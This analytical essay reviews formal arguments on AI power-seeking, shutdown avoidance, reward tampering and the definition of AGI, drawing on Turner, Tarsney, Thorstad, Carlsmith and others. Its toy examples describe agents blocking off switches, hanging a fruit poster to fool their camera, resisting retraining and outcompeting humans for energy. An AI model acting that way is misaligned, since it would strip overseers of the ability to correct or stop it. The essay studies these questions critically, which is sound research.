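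The fourth step needs the most capability. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* reports one of the assumptions behind it, that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in any winnable game. Here the game is over who controls the reward. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports a further conclusion that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. It might never have enough, since a little more energy could always make an interruption slightly less likely. But an agent that cared only about the next hour would have much less reason to build up its energy supply.

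*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes a principle called *current-RF optimization* and argues that it stops an agent from tampering with its reward function. Like the realistic agent, an agent that follows this principle judges possible futures by its current reward function. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' conclusion, because their agent has to infer its goal from a signal, while this one is given a function to apply. Even under this principle, a reward function that refers only to the scale reading would still reward the brick.

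### Do most goals favour staying switched on?

These results each concern a particular kind of goal, whereas Omohundro made a claim about nearly all goals. The best-known attempt to prove something that broad is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It models a world with finitely many states and an agent that always knows which state it is in. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The model doesn't assume human-like motives, so the objection that it imagines AI as a person doesn't apply.

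Suppose a computer can shut down, which is one permanent end state, or continue to any of three other permanent end states, say a greenhouse of tomatoes, cucumbers or peppers. It cares about average reward in the long run, so rewards on the way there don't matter. Draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. As with the randomly scored arrangements of the universe, each state is equally likely to come out on top, so

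$$P(\text{continuing is optimal}) = \tfrac34.$$

This holds even if the computer doesn't value its own existence. Continuing is the better choice more often because it leads to more of the end states. The result also depends on how much the computer values later rewards. If it must pass through a corridor to reach the three crops and cares only about its next state, it compares the reward for the corridor with the reward for shutdown, and each is higher half the time.

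Now change the distribution. Draw all four rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, then add a bonus $b$ to the reward for shutdown, where $b$ is also between 0 and 1. The best of the three crops beats a shutdown reward of $x$ with probability $1-x^3$, so

$$P(\text{continuing is optimal}) = \int_b^1 (1-x^3)\,dx = \tfrac34 - b + \tfrac{b^4}{4}.$$

| Bonus for shutdown | Probability that continuing is optimal |
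|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0% |

A bonus of 1 removes the computer's tendency to stay on. Its four options are the same, and only the rewards somebody chose have changed.

Turner and colleagues' theorem still holds in this case because "most" refers to a count of arrangements, not to probability. They rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. Four different rewards have 24 arrangements. One of the crops has the highest reward in 18 of them, which makes continuing optimal, and shutdown has it in the other six. They count rearranged distributions in the same way. The bonus of 1 could go to any of the four states, and in three of these cases continuing is always optimal.

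This method lets them state a result for *every* reward function without saying how likely each one is. For the same reason, no one can use the result to predict what a computer with a known reward function will do. They note that counting every rearrangement equally is a choice, and that people may be more likely to specify some than others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

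They define power as the value of the best future available from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and excluding the reward for the state itself. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, shutdown has a power of $\tfrac12$, the average of one draw. The position with all three crops still available has a power of $\tfrac34$, the average of the highest of three draws. This value happens to equal the probability above.

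More power isn't always better by this definition. In one example, going north leads to a state with a power of $\tfrac34$ and going north-east leads to one with a power of $\tfrac23$, but north-east is optimal twice as often because going north is a detour for most reward functions. So the claim that optimal agents tend to seek power doesn't follow from the definition of power alone.

The theorem requires that some relabelling of states maps the smaller set of options into the larger one. In the greenhouse, swapping the names "shutdown" and "tomatoes" does this. Real environments may lack such symmetries, especially when chance affects them irregularly.

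The assumption of optimality creates a larger gap between the theorem and trained systems. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with $10^{10^{10}}$ possible actions that can go left or right. On the left it can reach two end states, each by half of the available actions. On the right it can reach three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and every other action leads to the third. An optimal agent has more options on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more options on the left. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, and they conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they prove neither.

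### Dreamland and other objections

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help achieve many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and he thinks the power-seeking theorems don't establish it.

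He first objects that the theorem supports a different premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a machine harder to stop if it were trying to take over, but it doesn't show why the machine would try. This is a sound answer to the full argument for catastrophe, but the theorem also applies to machines without sinister goals. A computer whose only goal was to grow tomatoes would take some control away from the grower if it blocked its off switch, even if it never sought more control.

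His second objection concerns how one counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless internal states from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland has nine states, in each of which the computer counts sheep in a slightly different way, and the three crops remain, then the highest of the twelve independent rewards is in Dreamland with probability $9/12$. By the same argument that led to the prediction of resistance to shutdown, the computer will probably enter Dreamland. If this is right, developers could remove the danger by telling machines about Dreamland.

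The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would value the nine ways of counting sheep similarly because they are so alike. If they all have the same reward, Dreamland counts as a single state again, and continuing is optimal with probability $\tfrac34$. But this reply gives up the assumption that different states get unrelated rewards, which critics can then question for the crops too. If tomatoes, cucumbers and peppers always had equal rewards, shutdown would be optimal half the time. Splitting each crop into two states, with the lamp on and with the lamp off, could instead raise the probability of continuing to $6/7$. The probability therefore depends on how finely the world is divided into states and which differences the agent cares about.

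Thorstad calls his third objection *motivational inertness*. An agent maximises the rewards it actually has, and rearranging them on paper doesn't affect its behaviour. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it shuts down. A defender can answer that the designers were lucky, because slightly different training could easily have produced one of the other arrangements. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't cover training. To support it, the defender would need an estimate of how likely each arrangement is, given how people build these machines. The argument about random minds lacked the same kind of estimate.

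Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that training can produce a model that recognises what its instructions leave out. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because the test was only a conversation.

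The philosopher Dmitri Gallow's formal work supports a tendency to keep options open. But Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts disempowering people would help an agent do this, because a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options. An agent biased towards preserving its options also would not necessarily do everything possible to secure them. Gallow thinks a proof that power is useful risks being trivial, because power is useful by definition if it means the ability to achieve one's ends without cost.

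### A more general proof, and its price

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that no satisfactory general proof existed and tries to supply part of one. He considers an agent that faces a finite series of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome, rather than one that collects rewards as it moves between states. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities won't change. Its utility function is random in a weak sense: swapping outcomes doesn't change the odds, no range of utility functions is impossible, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

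In this setting, options are probability distributions over outcomes, and a position gives more power if it offers a wider range of options. Tarsney gives three precise definitions of "wider".

**Inclusion** means that one position offers everything another does and something more. Suppose one greenhouse can grow only tomatoes and another can grow tomatoes, cucumbers or peppers. With probability $\tfrac23$ a random agent's favourite isn't tomatoes, and it chooses the second greenhouse. If its favourite is tomatoes, it is indifferent and picks at random, so overall it chooses the second greenhouse $\tfrac23 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac56$ of the time. Tarsney proves that a random agent's probability of choosing the position that offers more is always above one half.

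**Interiority** means that one position improves on another in every direction, as extra money might if it raised the chance of success at any goal. A random agent then chooses the more powerful position with probability 1, because that position makes the agent's preferred outcome slightly more likely, whatever that outcome is.

**Inclusion after relabelling.** One position offers more than another if its options include all of the other's after the names of the outcomes are swapped, which is close to Turner and colleagues' idea. Suppose the first button gives a $\tfrac12$ chance of tomatoes, $\tfrac13$ of orchids and $\tfrac16$ of nothing. The second button lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with chances of $\tfrac13, \tfrac12, \tfrac16$ or $\tfrac16, \tfrac23, \tfrac16$ for the same outcomes. The second button offers more choice in this sense, but anyone who prefers tomatoes to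 orchids presses the first, and anyone who prefers orchids presses the second. A random agent is equally likely to press either, so the extra option makes no difference.

Tarsney uses the first two results to support the claim that survival is a widely shared instrumental goal. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, and a surviving agent could choose to do nothing, so survival appears to offer everything that destruction does. He admits that this is slightly idealised. For example, a greenhouse computer that shuts down may make room for a better controller, whereas one that sits idle may not.

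The results also bear on how far an agent will go. Suppose an attempt to gain power succeeds with probability $1-p$ and leads to a position worth $u_{+}$, but otherwise leads to disaster, worth $u_{-}$. The agent could also stay where it is, worth $u_0$. It makes the attempt if

$$p < \frac{u_{+} - u_0}{u_{+} - u_{-}}.$$

If the position with more power has utility 1, the present one 0.7 and disaster 0, the agent accepts up to a 30% risk of disaster. If its present position has utility 0.99, it accepts at most 1%. Interiority guarantees that the agent will accept *some* risk, but how much depends on its utilities, so Thorstad's objection about degree could still hold.

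Inclusion and interiority are rare in practice because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no instrumentally convergent notion of power can rank every pair of options. He argues that his results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every possible lottery available, including those any other position offers. But an agent deciding whether to seek that position has to consider the chance of failure. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, because it isn't clear that designers will find it hard to remove unwanted tendencies.

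### Which agents do the results cover?

| Result | Agents it covers | What the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the utility function (Everitt and colleagues) | Maximisers that foresee the effects of changing themselves | Judging the future by the present function |
| Falsifying observations (Ring and Orseau) | Agents that want particular observations or rewards | A utility function defined over observations |
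| Intervening in the reward (Cohen and colleagues) | Capable agents that learn their goal from reward | Planning for the reward itself, and being able to secure it |
| Avoiding shutdown for "most" reward functions (Turner and colleagues) | Optimal, patient agents in finite worlds they fully observe | Counting all rearrangements of the rewards equally |
| Preferring a position that includes another (Tarsney) | Expected utility maximisers with stable goals | Real choices in which one position includes the other |

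Nobody has proved Omohundro's claim for systems "of any design". Tarsney's result covers the widest range of goals, and the theorem about realistic agents also allows almost any goal. Neither covers the rule that opens the vents at 28 degrees, Wang's NARS or Drexler's collection of services whose votes form a cycle, because none of these has to maximise a stable utility function. Only agents with particular kinds of goal have an incentive to use the delusion box, and the argument about reward depends on a particular way of learning a goal. Turner and colleagues' theorem covers every reward function in a suitable world, but it only describes what happens across rearrangements of that function.

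Several results can apply to the same machine. Suppose a greenhouse computer evaluates possible futures with its present utility function, which depends only on camera images of red fruit. It will hang a poster of red fruit in front of the camera and protect the function from changes. If the grower tries to replace the function with one about actual tomatoes, the computer has a reason to prevent it, because the new function would lead it to take the poster down.

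## Can the analysis go ahead without a definition?

Proofs about an agent's goals begin by specifying the agent, as the 2012 commenter wanted. Most of the debate about AGI has skipped that step, and some researchers have refused to take part for that reason. Pat Hayes, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was asked when human-level AI would arrive and called the question unanswerable because he didn't think the common notion of human-level intelligence was meaningful. Muehlhauser quoted him in *What is Intelligence?*, a June 2013 MIRI post, but argued that people shouldn't wait for a precise definition before discussing AGI seriously.

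The best support for Muehlhauser's side comes from an argument that drops the word "intelligence" altogether and still reaches a dramatic conclusion.

### An explosion without intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. The machine it designed could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pointed out that this argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Some researchers deny both assumptions, so he rebuilt the argument from two capacities, neither of which has to be intelligence.

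The first capacity, $G$, has to amplify itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. The second, $H$, is something people care about that rises with $G$. For example, $G$ might be programming ability and $H$ skill at diagnosing plant diseases.

Let $G(x)$ be the amount of the first capacity that system $x$ has, and $G'(x)$ the highest amount in any system that $x$ could create. Chalmers assumes that people can create systems with more $G$ than they have themselves. He also assumes that in the line of ever more capable systems that starts with people, whenever $a$ has more $G$ than $b$,

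$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

Suppose human programmers score 100 and the best program they can write scores 110 as a programmer. That program is 1.1 times as good as they are, so it can write a program at least 1.1 times as good as their best one, which would score at least 121. That successor can write a program that scores 133. After 49 generations, the score is more than 100 times the human level.

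The link to $H$ can be looser. For any given level of skill at diagnosis, some level of programming ability, however high, must guarantee it. Both capacities then explode unless something intervenes, such as a war, a shortage of energy, or a decision not to build the next system.

Someone who thinks "intelligence" is a confused idea can't reject this conclusion for that reason. But each capacity still needs a measure, and whether the premises hold depends on the measure. Suppose we score programmers by the logarithm of their old score. People now score 2, their program scores 2.0414, and its successor scores 2.0828. The program is 1.0207 times as good as its makers, but its best creation is only 1.0203 times as good as theirs. The inequality fails, although the programs haven't changed. Chalmers saw this problem in the original argument and required a measure that fits people's intuitive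 idea of intelligence reasonably well. The rebuilt argument needs a similar restriction, so somebody has to say what makes one programmer 10% better than another. That is easier than defining intelligence, but it is the same kind of task.

The loose link between $G$ and $H$ also leaves open how much $G$ must grow to raise $H$. Chalmers gives an example in which a 100-fold increase in $H$ takes a 1,000-fold increase in $G$. If $G$ grows 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations. But suppose $G$ is programming ability and $H$ is skill at diagnosis, equal to the base-10 logarithm of $G$. Then $H$ still grows without limit, but a 100-fold increase from 2 to 200 takes nearly 4,800 generations.

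A definition wouldn't settle the most important dispute about the argument, because that dispute is about growth. If a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks returns are unlikely to diminish so quickly. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack adequate support. People can use evidence from programming to argue about this, whatever they mean by "intelligence".

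The method is less successful with goals. In discussing the values of the resulting systems, Chalmers assumes that they have goals, desires and preferences. He admits this may be "a sort of anthropomorphism" but keeps it as a working assumption. Motives also matter to the explosion, because he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines won't want to create the next system, or will stop others from doing so. His argument shows that one can reason about growing capacities without defining intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect the systems to want anything.

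### Three properties in place of "AGI"

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts goals on the list from the start. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: they make plans and carry them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
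- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

A system can have all three properties without being an AGI in any of the usual senses. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing". AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Thermostats and twitching robots don't plan. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't plan either, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

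He also lists what he isn't assuming. The planner needn't maximise expected utility or represent its objective explicitly. Its objectives may change with circumstances, and it may consist of many interacting systems that don't plan individually. The draft had no such list for either man to cite when XiXiDu accused Sotala of assuming a rigid utility function.

Carlsmith defines his subject first, although he calls it an "APS system" and leaves "AGI" undefined. His section on the three properties of such a system is close to the opening chapter that the commenter requested. Unlike most people who define AGI, he chose the properties by asking what a system must be like for arguments about the usefulness of power to apply to it, rather than what people mean by the term. An argument that starts this way doesn't need an agreed meaning for "AGI".

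The three properties don't make a system dangerous by themselves. Carlsmith says that he set the capability threshold with an eye to what is necessary for risk rather than what is sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. Five further premises concern matters such as whether developers have strong incentives to build these systems and how hard it is to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways. In the original version he put the chance that such systems become feasible by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance of catastrophe through all six premises at about 5%. The chance that the other five hold once the systems are feasible is then $0.05/0.65$, or about 8%. (He later raised the overall figure to more than 10%.)

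The list is also vague in places that matter. An "objective" can concern this afternoon or the next century, a difference Carlsmith treats separately. A system could have all three properties and still have no reason to resist retraining. Carlsmith's standard example of planning is what people do when, for instance, they arrange a trip from New York to San Francisco. A machine counts as planning if it is close enough to this for the same kind of prediction to work. This brings back the comparison with people, though only for planning. Carlsmith lists confusion about these concepts among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

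*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) nevertheless adopts the list and adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can look for evidence of this knowledge in a particular model without deciding whether the model is an AGI.

### Precision that came late

In his June post, Muehlhauser quoted Bertrand Russell's advice that one can't start with anything precise and has to achieve precision "as you go along". The physicist Milan Ćirković gave the example of number, a concept that nobody properly defined in the modern sense until the twentieth century, long after people had learned to count. The mathematician W. W. Sawyer wrote that mathematicians used $\sqrt{-1}$ for two hundred years before they found out what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results.

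The equation $x^3 = 15x + 4$ shows what they gained. The standard formula for such equations gives

$$x = \sqrt[3]{2 + 11\sqrt{-1}} + \sqrt[3]{2 - 11\sqrt{-1}},$$

which looks meaningless to somebody who knows only ordinary numbers. But if one treats $\sqrt{-1}$ as a number whose square is $-1$ and otherwise follows the usual rules of algebra, the cube roots turn out to be $2 + \sqrt{-1}$ and $2 - \sqrt{-1}$. The strange parts cancel, leaving $x = 4$. This is correct, since $4^3 = 64$ and $15 \times 4 + 4 = 64$.

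This is a good precedent for working with an undefined concept, but the mathematicians had rules for calculating with the sign and could check the answers without using it. People who argue about AGI have no agreed rule for what follows from "the AGI has a goal", and they can't check a prediction about a superintelligence by putting it back into an equation.

Muehlhauser's own example, the self-driving car, is closer to AI. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. Engineers could measure accident rates, speed, and how long a car went without help, and try to improve them. They didn't first have to decide whether Navlab was a self-driving car.

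But improving a car is different from drawing conclusions about all cars of a certain kind. Suppose somebody in 1995 had argued that self-driving cars would let blind people travel alone. Navlab was a counterexample if it counted as a self-driving car, because someone had to take over for the other 1.8% of the trip, but it was irrelevant if the term covered only cars that never need a driver. The argument about unfriendly AGI also makes a prediction about a whole class of systems, so engineers' success without a definition is weak evidence that the argument doesn't need one.

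*What is AGI?*, Muehlhauser's August 2013 post for MIRI, gives the term some content by offering four tests, in roughly increasing order of difficulty. The tests are whether a machine can fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and images, make coffee in an unfamiliar house, earn a university degree, and do economically important jobs. Muehlhauser leaned towards the last, Nils Nilsson's "employment test", and expected to choose a new working definition within 20 years.

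He had a good reason to keep it provisional, because an early, precise definition can focus attention on the wrong thing. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", and as late as 1976 Good thought that grandmaster chess would bring machines very close to ultraintelligence. If AI researchers had defined AGI as championship chess, they would have had an exact definition and declared success when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

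The working definitions are tests of whether AGI has been achieved, though, and they help little in reasoning about its goals. Suppose an assessor follows Muehlhauser's suggestion and sets a vocational exam for every job on a list. A collection of separate programs, one for each job, might pass them all. It would resemble his "Kludge AI", a bundle of narrow algorithms that he doesn't count as generally intelligent because it might not be able to transfer what it learns from one domain to another. Like other measures of performance, the exams also wouldn't show what goals the machine has.

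### From the grower's words to a formula

The strongest objection to demanding a formal definition is that formal methods can't produce one. Perlis (1982) wrote in *Epigrams on Programming*, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A formal step applies exact rules to an exact statement, so somebody has to write the first exact statement without such rules.

Suppose a grower tells a programmer to keep the plants healthy. The programmer writes "at most 5% of the leaves are yellow", and a mathematician proves that the greenhouse computer will always meet this condition. The computer may meet it by picking off the yellow leaves. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that the program meets the written condition. Nobody can prove that the condition matches what the grower meant without first having a formula for that meaning, which is what the programmer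 was trying to write.

The epigram, which the 2012 commenter applied to human intentions, also applies to the demand for a definition of AGI. Stipulating a list of properties is easy, but nobody can prove that the list describes the machine people were worried about. If critics refused to discuss AGI until they had a *provably correct* definition, they would never discuss it.

This doesn't excuse leaving the definition out. Programmers write specifications every day by asking questions, trying examples and correcting mistakes. The programmer in the greenhouse could show the grower the stripped plants, hear the complaint and add a condition about the total number of leaves. These methods are informal, but they produce a better formal statement than the first one.

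### Judging a replacement

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of *explication* offers a way to judge such results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes explication as deliberately replacing a defective everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. Carnap's four criteria for the replacement are similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

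Replacing "hot" with a temperature in degrees meets all four criteria well. The new concept is similar to the old one because thermometer readings mostly agree with what people call hot. It is exact because two growers who read the same thermometer get the same number. It is fruitful because it appears in many useful generalisations, such as the temperature range in which tomato seeds germinate. It is also simple. The match isn't perfect, because on a cold morning a metal rail feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. People accept this difference because they find the new concept more useful than the old one.

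We can compare replacements for "AGI" in the same way. The ratings below are rough judgements of how useful each one is for working out what such a machine would do with its goals.

| Replacement | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness for this purpose | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A high universal-intelligence score** | Fair, since it requires breadth but counts environments nobody cares about | High, once somebody picks a reference machine and a pass mark | Low, because the environment supplies the goal | High |
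| **Passing the employment test** | High | Fair, since it needs a list of jobs and exams | Low, because it covers only performance | Fair |
| **Carlsmith's three properties** | Fair, since a system can have them without being broad | Low | High, because arguments about power use all three | Fair |

The ratings would change with the purpose. For example, an economist who wants to forecast wages would find the employment test the most fruitful of the three. Carnap's criteria therefore don't pick out one correct definition of AGI, but people can use them to give reasons for preferring one, so stipulating a definition need not be arbitrary.

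Similarity is harder to judge for intelligence than for heat. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, which both describes something and evaluates it, as "brave" does. Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Someone who only wants to predict the machine's behaviour can drop the evaluation, as Muehlhauser and Helm did when they replaced "intelligence" with "optimization power". Dropping the evaluation is harder for a government that attaches rights or duties to the word "intelligence".

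Explication also works better for "AGI" than for human intentions, the commenter's other problem. A small mismatch between "hot" and temperature does little damage, but according to Sotala's fourth premise, a powerful machine may exploit any mismatch between what people want and the formula that replaces it. A formula that is similar and fruitful could therefore still be disastrous, and Carnap's criteria don't specify how similar it must be.

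### Which work needs the word?

Aguilera Briones wrote the preprint, from June 2026, for one purpose: settling whether a given system is an AGI. It presents DAF-AGI, a framework for assessing definitions. An assessor grades each definition as low, partial or high on five points:

- whether it provides a test;
- whether it requires breadth;
- whether it states what role autonomy plays;
- how precisely it specifies the standard of comparison;
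- whether its meaning stays comparable when somebody revises it.

The assessor then records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

As a test case, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are already AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It could hold only under a definition based on performance at chosen tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, under Chollet's definition, and under the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also refers to a well-educated adult but requires systems to match that adult on all ten abilities. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence about how much labour the systems could replace.

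These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, including a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, so they don't apply to GPT-6 Astra. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other assessors would agree. Still, the trial shows how one phrase, "a well-educated adult", can lead to opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

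Aguilera Briones concludes that judging whether AGI has arrived requires a fixed definition, as do regulations and contracts that depend on that judgment. Research on deceptive behaviour, human oversight or dangerous capabilities doesn't need one, because it concerns what systems do.

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is a good test of the first half. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025 the companies announced that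 a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, although the announcement doesn't say so directly.

The two companies did need something more definite than the charter, as Aguilera Briones would expect. But a contract can also work by naming someone to decide, as theirs did with the panel, or by making payments depend on something other than AGI. We may also learn little about a machine from a contractual definition. The profit test is exact enough for accountants, but a set of narrow and very popular products might satisfy it.

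Researchers can test particular systems without defining AGI. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in 30 of 100 trials. Researchers can report this without calling the model an AGI, though they have to define "shutdown" and decide what counts as the model. To predict what next year's model will do, they also need to know why this one interfered. If a line in the prompt caused the interference, a model with a different prompt may not interfere. If the cause was a long-term objective that training produced, other models with the same training may interfere too.

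The argument about unfriendly AGI belongs to neither half, because it doesn't claim that AGI has arrived, and it concerns machines that nobody can test because nobody has built them. Readers know these machines only by the properties the writer gives them, so the writer needs to list those properties, as Carlsmith does, even if nobody ever agrees on what "AGI" means.

Sotala's premise 4 remains plausible if "the AGI" is replaced with a system that has Carlsmith's three properties, since a capable planner that understands power could exploit a gap between concepts. Premise 7, that people can't read the machine's concepts, doesn't follow from the three properties, because a planner could store its concepts in a readable form. To support premise 7, Sotala would have to add a fourth property, that the system learns its concepts in a form nobody can interpret.
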